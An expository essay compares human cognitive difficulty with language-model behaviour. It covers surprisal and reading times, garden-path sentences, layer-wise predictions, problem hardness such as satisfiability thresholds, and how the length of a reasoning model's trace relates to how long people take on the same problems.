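In self-paced reading, a sentence first appears as a row of dashes. Each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one, and the time between presses is the reading time. In eye-tracking, a camera records where the reader looks. Gaze duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it, while go-past time also includes any looking back before the reader moves on. Difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next one or two, so researchers usually take the preceding words into account.

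Researchers also need to estimate each word's probability. The traditional method is to ask people to complete unfinished sentences and count their answers. This works for likely words, but Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that comparing two unlikely ones, such as "banana" and "cassowary" after "I purchased a", could take many millions of participants. A language model assigns a probability to both at once. Researchers then predict reading times from word length, frequency and similar properties, and measure the model's fit by how much adding its surprisals improves the prediction.

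In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy reported that reading time varies with the logarithm of a word's probability, as the theory requires. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) cite two larger studies that support this. One found a linear effect of surprisal in more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, and the other found that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

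The effect is small. In 2024, Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to estimate that reading time increases by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. At that rate, "postman" would take 8 milliseconds longer than "cat". Timkey, Dillon and Linzen report the estimate in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026).

### What the straight line leaves open

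We would expect a straight line if readers identified each word by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which halved the remaining probability. They would need two questions for a word of probability 1/4 and six for one of probability 1/64. But as with Sternberg's memorised lists, a different process could produce the same line. Readers might adjust all their beliefs at once and take longer over larger adjustments.

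A language model does no extra work for a surprising word, because it calculates the probabilities of "cat" and "postman" in the same forward pass, before it receives either word. The 6 bits therefore describe the model's output and are not an index of its effort in Pylyshyn's sense. The 2 milliseconds per bit come from human data.

A good fit is therefore evidence that readers are sensitive to predictability and that the model's probabilities resemble theirs. As with Centaur's entropies, we can infer little from it about how the readers or the model arrive at those probabilities.

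### Better predictors, worse fits

Early studies found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisals fitted reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit got worse as the models got larger.

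The larger models predicted reading times especially badly for names. They easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but people take longer to read names than ordinary nouns. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. The average surprisal of such words was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest.

Errors on these words affected the predictions for others. Because a large model's surprisals are low overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. It then predicts reading times that are too long for verbs such as "should", whose surprisal differs by less than a bit between small and large models.

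In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), the same researchers varied the amount of training and found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens. The decline may have occurred because large models had seen the test passages in training. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, largely ruled this out by reproducing the reversal with training text that barely overlapped with the passages.

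Oh and Linzen think the main problem is that the models retain too much. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also have near-perfect access to the words they have just processed. When a passage is repeated, they predict the second occurrence with almost complete certainty, but people do not speed up as much as they would if they remembered it word for word. Several studies have improved the fit to human reading times by limiting a model's access to earlier words.

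*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests that readers don't have time to use the whole context. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the brain typically starts preparing to move the eyes off a word no more than 450 milliseconds after the eyes landed on the previous word. At that point it is probably still retrieving the previous word's meaning, so it is unlikely to have fitted that word into the sentence. Readers may therefore often rely on simpler statistics, such as how frequently one word follows another.

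To test this, Michaelov and Levy estimated word probabilities by counting sequences in very large collections of text. Probabilities based on single words or pairs correlated more strongly with reading times than those based on three to five words. They also examined Pythia, a family of open language models, using copies saved at different points in training. The copies whose surprisals were closest to those from simple counts generally matched reading times best.

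Both explanations attribute the reversal to the models' probabilities, so it doesn't refute surprisal theory. But it is evidence against treating large models as copies of human readers, because if a model's predictions differ from people's, the two are not even weakly equivalent at predicting words. Michaelov and Levy's results also show that a table of word pairs, which has no grammar or layers, can fit reading times well.

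### Sentences that mislead

Most people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. Adding "that was" after "horse" prevents the misreading, so researchers can compare how long people spend reading the same final words in the two versions.

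In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen used these sentences to test surprisal theory. They estimated from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then used that rate to predict the slowdown in misleading sentences. If surprisal explains all the difficulty, the same rate should work for both.

Surprisal badly underestimated how much readers slowed down in Huang's study, which timed 2,000 people. In sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", they took over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal for these words was only about 4 bits higher, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds. This calculation is simplified. Yoshida and colleagues describe the study's own estimates as between a tenth and a thirtieth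 of the human slowdown.

People may slow down this much because they find the words far less predictable than GPT-2's probabilities imply, but that is conceivable only if they have more or less excluded the correct reading. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds requires an extra 150 bits, so people would have to find these words 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, times less probable in the misleading sentence.

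Timkey and colleagues tested whether people exclude the correct interpretation because they can keep only a few in mind. They used language models that build explicit grammatical analyses, and limited how many each model could keep, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping between two and ten generally increased the predicted slowdown. Keeping only one didn't help, because the model then analysed even the clear sentences poorly. All the predictions were still far too small, even when they removed every correct analysis. The models had not learned how badly "remained" fits the mistaken reading. Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers probably do something extra, such as going back to reanalyse the sentence.

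Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure how much each word changes a program's beliefs about the structure of the sentence, apart from the words themselves. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so their last words should change these beliefs by similar amounts, although "table" is much more surprising. In a misleading sentence, the critical word causes a large change. This measure fitted people's reading times on such sentences better than surprisal did. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) had earlier tried giving structure its own weight, but it kept surprisal as the measure and still predicted too little difficulty.

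Yoshida and colleagues showed that surprisal can account for most of the slowdown after all. They trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals would predict people's reading times on misleading sentences, and tested it on sentences with different verbs. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 model predicted at the word after "remained".

| Misleading sentence | Clear version adds | Before training | After training |
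|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma | 15% | 73% |

The extra training also improved the fit to ordinary reading times, and training on one type of misleading sentence improved the predictions for the others. So the model did not just memorise the delays. But it became worse at predicting text. On one collection of stories, its average surprisal rose by about 0.6 bits per token.

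The method couldn't reproduce every kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", a slowdown that many linguists attribute to the effort of remembering the reporter for longer. After similar training on such sentences, the best model predicted only 22% of this slowdown.

Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can keep training models until the surprisals match the reading times. That worry seems right, since their model's probabilities come partly from the reading times they are supposed to explain. Pylyshyn would want separate evidence that people have those probabilities. Sentence completion can't provide it, because the relevant words are so unlikely that hardly anyone would write them. For now, the result shows that surprisal could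 explain the slowdown, and the case for reanalysis is weaker than it looked when every model failed.

### Predictions from earlier layers

Strong equivalence depends on intermediate states, so it makes more sense to look for something like human processing effort in a language model's layers than in its output. The model settles some predictions in the first few layers and keeps changing others until the last.

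The point at which a model's prediction settles is an indirect measure of effort, because the model runs every layer even on an easy word. Engineers can build models that stop once the prediction has settled, and those models would use less computation on easy words. In an ordinary model, the settling point shows at most how much of the computation the prediction needed.

Researchers use the logit lens to read a prediction from a middle layer. They skip the remaining layers and apply the model's final step, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. The tuned lens refines this method by first applying a correction learned separately for each layer.

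Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both methods to compare predictions from the internal layers of 21 models with 15 sets of human data. Early layers usually fitted self-paced reading times and gaze durations best. Later layers tended to fit slower measures better, including the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. They also better fitted data from the maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues a sentence.

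One collection of stories had data from both self-paced reading and the maze task. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the layers fitted the self-paced times about three times as well as the last fifth did. For the maze task, the last fifth fitted about twenty times as well as the first with the logit lens, but only about four times as well with the tuned lens.

The size reversal also largely disappeared when Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer. Larger models then generally fitted at least as well as smaller ones, though not for the maze task on those stories or for several languages other than English. Larger models tend to have more layers, so there are more chances for one to fit by luck. But luck would hardly explain the result in the reading data with the clearest reversal, where around 80% of a large model's inner layers typically beat the best final-layer result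 in its family.

Other results are less consistent. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that surprisals computed from the last layers with the logit lens tended to fit eye-tracking data best. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group found that early layers fit ordinary reading better, while deeper layers better captured the difficulty of complicated grammar.

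Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that a model's early layers make less use of context, and that their surprisals are closer to those calculated from word pairs. This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's results and suggests that early layers may fit reading times because their predictions are crude in the same way as a hurried reader's. That explanation is simpler than a correspondence between early layers and a reader's first 200 milliseconds. If it is right, the match is still between two sets of predictions, and it doesn't show that the model and the reader produce them by similar steps.

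### How late a prediction settles

Tracking how probabilities change from layer to layer comes closer to comparing processes. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked at questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. They compared the probabilities of the two cities at every layer. On such questions, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, tended to give the wrong city the higher probability in its middle layers and the right one by the end. GPT-2 gave the wrong city the higher probability throughout, while the very large Llama 3.1 405B did so for the right one.

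The researchers also recorded how long people took to type the capitals and how often they pressed backspace. They compared 18 language models with people on these questions and on tasks involving animal categories and logic. In many cases, measures of how a model's preference changed across its layers helped predict people's accuracy and response times, even after the researchers accounted for the final probabilities. This is evidence that the models resemble people in more than their output, though Hu and colleagues compared only overall features of the two processes and did not try to match individual layers with moments in a person's thinking.

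Riccio and Maturo applied a similar idea to reading. They defined a word's resolution depth as

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|,

where sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. D is low if most of the change happens in early layers and high if it happens in late ones. In a model with four layers, suppose one word's surprisal goes from 12 bits to 5, 4, 4 and 4, and another's goes from 12 to 12, 12, 11 and 4. Both words end at 4 bits, but D is 0.16 for the first and 0.84 for the second.

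Across eight collections of English reading data and ten models, people took longer to read words with a higher D than equally surprising words with a lower D, and they were also slower on the next word. The gain in fit disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers.

The effect improved the fit only about 2% as much as surprisal did. It also varied considerably between collections. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight as a sample of all such collections, they could not distinguish the average gain from zero. The GPT-2 and Pythia results each depended on a single collection.

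Even a reliable effect would have two possible explanations. Words that need more computation may take people longer to read, as a shared measure of effort would predict. Alternatively, readers' own probabilities may lie between the predictions of different layers, so that D merely corrects the estimate of how predictable a word is. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because a word's average surprisal across all the layers, which ignores their order, produced about half of D's gain alone. Riccio and Maturo suggest testing the two explanations with experiments that change how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability the same.

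## Difficulty that lies in the problem and difficulty that lies in the solver

Readers and language models might both need more computation for the same words and still process them differently, because some problems may be hard for every method. For example, multiplying ten-digit numbers takes longer than multiplying two-digit ones, however a person does it. The school method needs 100 single-digit multiplications instead of 4. The ancient Egyptian method, which repeatedly doubles one number and adds up the doublings it needs, takes up to 33 doublings instead of 6. Two people using different methods would both find the longer problem harder, so we could not tell from the match how either of them multiplied.

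Two systems that struggle with the same problems may compute in the same way, but the main rival explanation is that the problems themselves are hard. To test that explanation, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from timing either system. Computer scientists have developed such measures for certain puzzles.

### Puzzles on the edge of being solvable

In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to meet a list of conditions all at once. For example, a host might draw up a guest list under conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Each guest is a variable with two settings, invited or not. In the standard version, 3-SAT, each condition has three options, and at least one must hold. With few conditions, many guest lists work and one is easy to find. With very many, the conditions conflict, often obviously. In large random problems, the chance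 that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at around 4.27 conditions per variable, and computer programs take longest, on average, near this threshold.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether people struggle there too. Participants saw each condition as a light bulb with three switches and had to decide whether all the bulbs could be lit. Each problem had five variables and 10, 24 or 35 conditions, and the threshold for problems this small is about 24 conditions. Another group worked on the travelling salesman problem, in which they judged whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. The researchers compared both with an earlier experiment on the knapsack problem, in which people judge whether some selection of items reaches a target value without exceeding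 a weight limit. The travelling salesman and knapsack problems also have thresholds.

| Problem | Time limit | Average accuracy | Odds of a correct answer near the threshold, compared with elsewhere | Variation in accuracy explained by closeness to the borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 40 seconds | 85% | about 1/8 | 74% |
| Satisfiability | 110 seconds | 87% | about 1/5 | 17% |
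| Knapsack | 25 seconds | 83% | about 1/4 | 47% |

The last column uses a measure of how close each individual problem comes to having a different answer. For the knapsack problem it is

|target value − best possible value| / total value of all the items.

If the items are worth 100 altogether and the best selection that fits is worth 61, a target of 60 scores 0.01 and a target of 30 scores 0.31. The lower the score, the more often people were wrong.

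Response times fit the pattern less well. People took about 5 seconds longer near the threshold on the travelling salesman problem, and about 16 seconds longer on satisfiability after the researchers adjusted for the number of conditions. Without that adjustment, people were slowest on the satisfiability problems with 35 conditions, presumably because there was more to read. People can also stop before time runs out. In a knapsack experiment described in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, they had five minutes for each problem and almost never used all of it.

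Franco and colleagues conclude that hardness stems partly from the problem itself, whatever the algorithm or device. It can't stem entirely from the problem, because a program that has stored the answer to any single problem can look it up in one step. The measures predict the performance of many ordinary methods, and Franco and colleagues use them to rule out one method, trying settings at random. People who did this would search equally long on every unsolvable problem, since there is nothing to find. But the measures predicted some of the variation among unsolvable problems, so people were probably using logic to exclude many possibilities at once.

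Other measures of difficulty refer to a particular method. The greedy way to pack a knapsack is to take items in order of value per unit of weight until no more fit. *Not so smart?*, an experiment on drugs and mental effort, measured difficulty as the number of items that must already be in the knapsack before greedy packing can fill the rest correctly. People solved 50.3% of the problems and did worse on those that needed more items already in place. That would make sense if they packed greedily and then made corrections, but these problems may also be hard for people who use another method.

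### Language models near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) presented satisfiability problems with up to ten variables as the task of choosing a menu to suit a group of diners. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on either side of the threshold, but near it they were right only about 10% of the time. They also did better when more of the possible menus worked, as Franco's participants had with their switches. People, conventional programs and language models are unlikely to share one algorithm, so the fact that they all have difficulty near the threshold is good evidence that the difficulty lies in the problems.

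The fifth model, an early reasoning model called DeepSeek R1, did better near the threshold than the others did away from it, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many menus worked. Its reasoning traces often resembled a systematic search, in which it tried a setting, followed the consequences and went back if they led to a contradiction. How much accuracy drops near the threshold therefore depends partly on the model.

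Accuracy can also fall because a system gives the same answer to almost every problem. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models and found that most called nearly every formula satisfiable. A system that always gives this answer is right about almost all problems with few conditions, half of those at the threshold and almost none beyond it, without solving any of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of formulas that differed by a small edit, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model got both right. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, got both right for 79% of pairs with 25 variables. With 50 variables, the figure was 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished.

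The number of conditions per variable in a formula usually goes together with the work a conventional program has to do. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separated the two by using two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with nearly the same number of conditions per variable. At about 60 variables, the program typically ran into 5,550 contradictions before settling the harder kind and 117 before settling the easier kind. Two language models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3, were more accurate on the easier kind, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate on it. The small size of the formulas given to the models weakens this evidence. They had 12 to 30 variables, and up to 24 variables the program ran into only about three and a half times as many contradictions on the harder kind.

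Verma's other, more telling test used formulas that encode the claim that several pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Renaming the variables and shuffling the conditions reduced Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to about 7%. These changes affect neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof in a standard logical system, so the added difficulty came from the solver.

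### Checking "more than half"

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that one task needs a more powerful machine than another. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* (Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2014) discusses work that builds on the logician Johan van Benthem's treatment of phrases such as "every" and "more than half" as simple machines.

Suppose a machine looks at coloured dots one at a time. To check that every dot is red, it only has to remember whether it has seen one that isn't. To check that at least three are red, it needs four states, for none, one, two, and three or more. To check that more than half are red, it has to keep track of the difference between the number of red dots and the number of other dots. That difference can grow without limit, so no machine with a fixed number of states can do this for every collection.

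Jakub Szymanik and his colleagues found that the kind of machine a phrase requires predicts how long people take to judge sentences containing it. This is a clear case of difficulty that lies in the problem, since any system that checks the dots one by one needs the extra memory. For the same reason, the result doesn't show which method people use. One person might count both colours and compare the totals, while another keeps a running score, and both would be slower on "more than half" than on "every".

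Varying the size of the problem can still help identify the method used to solve it, as with searches of a list. Isaac and colleagues note that predictions about how speed changes with size can show when people switch algorithms, for instance when they count objects in view.

### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much common hardness matters. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose we are 20% confident that a person and a program share an algorithm, and that if they do, their complexity profiles will match with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the problems are hard for most methods, so that the profiles would match with probability 0.8 even if the algorithms were different. After seeing a match, our confidence should be

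(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.82 ≈ 22%.

The match has taught us almost nothing. But if different algorithms would match with a probability of only 0.1, our confidence should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 69%.

A mismatch would lower our confidence to 11% in the first case and 3% in the second.

Ten independent matches of the weak kind would raise our confidence only from 20% to about 45%. But if all ten tasks are hard for the same reason, such as having more steps, the matches are not independent and may provide little more evidence than one would. Researchers would learn more from a match on a difficulty that no analysis of the problem predicts.

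### When logic conflicts with belief

The argument "all sparrows have wings, some things with wings are birds, so some sparrows are birds" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Replacing "birds" with "aeroplanes" shows this, because the premises stay true while the conclusion becomes false. The two arguments have the same form and are almost equally long, so a measure of logical complexity gives no reason to expect one to be harder than the other.

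In a 1983 experiment cited in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues gave new arguments to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups were more accurate when belief supported the logically correct answer. The same individual arguments also tended to be difficult for both, even among arguments of the same type. Across the study's tasks, the models' confidence was related to people's response times.

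The difficulty of the problems themselves cannot explain this match, but shared beliefs might. Models learn from text written by people, so they pick up many of the same beliefs, and any method that lets beliefs affect judgements of logic will tend to go wrong in the same places. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, however, where people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, large models generally did better than people and made different mistakes.

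In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) later looked for a mechanism inside the models. They compared a model's average internal activity when it called statements true with its activity when it called them false, and did the same for "valid" and "invalid". In the two models they examined most closely, the two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the difference for truth to the model's activity could change whether it judged an argument valid. The most influential explanation of the human bias is that quick intuition competes with slower deliberation. People's brains may also represent truth and validity in similar ways, but the mistakes that people and models share do not show this.

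The bias shrinks when models write out their reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured it as the average accuracy gained when belief agrees with logic, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (belief fully determines the answer). Step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models tested still had a significant bias. The same model can therefore resemble people closely or hardly at all, depending on whether it writes out its reasoning first.

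### When the right answer is improbable text

Some difficulties come from how a system was trained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, and that they would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. GPT-4's trouble counting to 29 is one such difficulty.

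Reasoning models at first reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. It decoded 92% of messages when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when the answer was very improbable. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

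A shift of 13 places turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 12 turns it into "omf". Someone who decodes by counting back through the alphabet has slightly less to do when the shift is 12. But a shift of 13 is much more common online, and o1 used far fewer tokens on it, with almost the same accuracy for both. Its token use therefore depended on how familiar the task was and not just on how many letters there were to count.

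People can also guess the rest of a half-decoded message more easily if it is an ordinary sentence, so the effect of probable answers may not be peculiar to machines. McCoy and colleagues did not test people. To use these results as evidence that people and machines use different methods, researchers would need to give people the same ciphers and find that their difficulties follow a different pattern.

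### Easy for people, hard for models

By 2026, some of the most widely used measures of AI progress compare difficulty for models with difficulty for people. METR, which evaluates AI models, ranks mostly software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

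Time horizons are useful because models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Almost any solver that occasionally slips would show the same pattern. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. The pattern can hold even if the system takes different steps from a person, as long as tasks with more steps for people also tend to have more steps for the system.

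Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had answered incorrectly. A typical question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four similar ones. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people answered its original question correctly.

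The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries for 86% of groups. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right for only 70% of groups, but it did so for 92%. Most of its errors came from a few questions that it kept getting wrong, so it has a stable profile of difficulty. No equivalent figure exists for people, who answered only one question from each group, once.

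Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. In another 8%, a model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question that had been changed, such as a well-known riddle with an altered condition. These latter errors look like a remnant of the effect McCoy and his colleagues predicted.

Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 types of question by difficulty and found that the order for models was roughly the reverse of the order for people, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were among their least accurate at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The selection method may exaggerate this contrast, because the researchers only used questions that a model had answered incorrectly. A logic question that a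 good model gets wrong is probably tricky for people too, whereas a model may fail on a simple picture. Still, difficulty shared by people and models would push the correlation up, so much of the difficulty here must lie in the solvers.

Extra effort also helped much more with some types of question than with others. Raising the reasoning setting of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's largest current model, from low to high increased the share of groups it got fully correct from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to check its arithmetic, but it may help little if the model has misread the picture.

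## Reasoning models write more where people take longer

Even at a fixed reasoning setting, a reasoning model writes far more on some problems than on others, so researchers can compare the lengths of its traces with the times people take on the same problems. This is closer to what Pylyshyn had in mind than comparing people's times with surprisal or with Centaur's entropies, because a model runs more forward passes when it writes a longer trace.

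### Seven tasks

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda and his colleagues at MIT published the best-known comparison of this kind, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, in *PNAS*. They gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, the model that had done best near the threshold on satisfiability puzzles. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the model's traces.

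The problems came from seven tasks. The sizes below come from two later papers on the same tasks. The last row is from Wang (2026), *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, and the other rows are from Hu and Wang (2026), *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

| Task | What people had to do | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words (two tasks) | Add or subtract two or three numbers | 84 each | 60 people |
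| Syllogisms | Solve short problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 people |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning | Draw a conclusion from a chain of comparisons | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning | Make a causal judgement about a short story | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC | Infer how one coloured grid turns into another, then apply the rule to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

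Within every task, the problems that took people longer tended to get longer traces. The average correlation was 0.57 (de Varda, 2025), so in a typical task trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Across the seven tasks, average time and average trace length correlated at 0.97. Arithmetic had the shortest average times and traces, and ARC had the longest. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

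### Why 0.97 carries less weight than it seems to

The correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven tasks. If we treat them as a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a single extreme point can produce a high correlation. Suppose six tasks have the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), where the first number is how long people take and the second is how much the model writes, both measured from some average. Their correlation is zero. Adding a seventh task at (10, 10) raises it to 0.96.

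ARC could have had the same effect as that seventh task. But when Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on only the other six tasks, the correlation between task averages was still about 0.89. There are 720 ways to match six averages with six others, and their significance test implies that only about 12 of these would give a correlation at least as strong. So the agreement across tasks does not depend on ARC alone.

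A more serious limitation is that the tasks differ in many ways at once. An ARC puzzle has more to look at than a sum, takes more steps and needs a longer answer, so almost any system that solves both step by step will do more work on the puzzle. The problems within a task are much more alike, so a correlation of 0.57 among them is better evidence that the same things are hard for people and the model, although some of that difficulty may still come from the problems themselves.

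De Varda also reports a correlation of 0.92 when the individual problems from all seven tasks go into one pool. This adds little to the other two figures. If a share *s* of the variation in both times and trace lengths lies between tasks, the pooled correlation is roughly

*s* × 0.97 + (1 − *s*) × 0.57.

With *s* at seven eighths, this comes to 0.92. The pooled figure is high because sums and ARC puzzles differ so much in how long people take and how much the model writes, not because the length of the model's output is a good predictor of which of two sums will take a person longer.

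The researchers drew a fairly narrow conclusion. In the abstract of an earlier version, which covered four kinds of reasoning, they wrote that "reasoning models mirror core features of problem and task complexity in human cognition". According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, De Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, who led the team, also describe the match as one way the models think like people. They did not conclude that the models recreate human intelligence. They still wanted to know whether the models represent information as the brain does, and how those representations become solutions. In Pylyshyn's terms, they claimed that the complexity profiles were similar but left open whether the algorithms were the same. Their claim still drew several published objections.

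### Choosing the better explanation

A model might match people's times by recognising problems that look hard. Some forms of syllogism are harder than others, and a model that has learned which ones could write more in response to them without needing to do more work. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with a task whose difficulty does not show in its form. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a very short story and two accounts of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the story ends with the performers having to pretend that something was part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in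 the grammar or logic of the problem indicates that.

Each of 120 people judged 40 of the 160 problems, which ranged from 19 to 70 words. Longer problems take longer to read, and problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. A model may also write more about a longer problem because there is more to discuss. If problem length correlated with the length of the model's traces at 0.5, response times and trace lengths would correlate at about 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.34 even if problem length were the only thing connecting them.

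Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part that length can explain. If *t* is response time, *w* is trace length and *l* is the length of the problem, the formula is

*r* = (*r*ₜw − *r*ₜₗ *r*wₗ) / √[(1 − *r*ₜₗ²)(1 − *r*wₗ²)].

In the example, a raw correlation of 0.34 shrinks to roughly zero, and one of 0.55 shrinks to 0.33.

With this control, the partial correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Model size made little difference. GPT-OSS-20B came second with 0.41, ahead of models more than thirty times as large. The average across models was close to the 0.43 that de Varda's team found for syllogisms and higher than their 0.27 for relational reasoning.

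DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's training in reasoning, scored 0.20. V3 wrote out its steps only because Arthur prompted it to. If there were no real difference between the two models, a gap at least this large would still appear about 22% of the time, so Arthur could not conclude that R1 matched people better. We also can't conclude that the two are equal, because a gap of this size would need around 400 problems to count as reliable by the same test. This uncertainty makes all the other correlations harder to interpret, because part of the match may come from the way any language model explains itself when a story is confusing, rather than from what reasoning models learn in training.

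People and models also tended to make errors on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the answers. Another possibility is that some official answers are not clearly better than the alternatives. People who do no better than chance may disagree with the answer key, and a model may disagree with it for the same reason.

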